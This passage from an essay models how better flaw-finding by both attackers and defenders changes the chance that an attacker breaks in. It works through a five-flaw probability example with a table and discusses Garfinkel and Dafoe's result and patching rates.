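A small example shows why. Suppose a program has five flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The defender repairs a share *f* of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and can still use it is

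*p* × (1 − *f* × *p*).

The table gives the chance that at least one of the five flaws lets the attacker in.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Defender repairs every flaw it finds | Defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 39% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% |
| 90% | 38% | 97% |
| 99% | 5% | 97% |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the danger rises until each side finds half of the flaws, and then falls. When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the repairs seldom stop the attacker. When both find nearly all of them, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker discovers. In general, the danger peaks at *p* = 1/(2*f*), where *p* is the share of flaws each side finds and *f* is the share of its own finds that the defender repairs. If the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, better searching by both sides always helps the attacker.

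Two sides with similar models will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first would do better than in the table. But the example also keeps the number of flaws fixed, which is too optimistic because programmers keep writing new code.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is therefore encouraging for defenders mainly where flaws are fixed quickly. Browsers that update themselves may already be near or past the turning point. Most organisations are probably not near it, since those in Verizon's study fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws on CISA's list.
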